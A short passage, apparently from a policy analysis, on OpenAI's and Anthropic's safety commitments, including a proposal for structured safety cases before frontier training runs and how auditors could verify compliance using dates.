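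OpenAI also made vaguer commitments. In September it said that it would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and would advocate international ways to decide when development should slow or stop. It can keep both without delaying a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1, went further by proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described these as early guidelines, so continuing a run without such a document would not yet break a promise. If OpenAI adopts the rule, an auditor could check compliance by comparing the date of each document with the date the run resumed.

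Anthropic's next pretraining run is a chance to test its finding sooner. The company's embedded evaluators could publish the start date set in plans made before 30 November, and later the actual start date. If the two dates are less than six weeks apart, Anthropic will have broken a definite promise.
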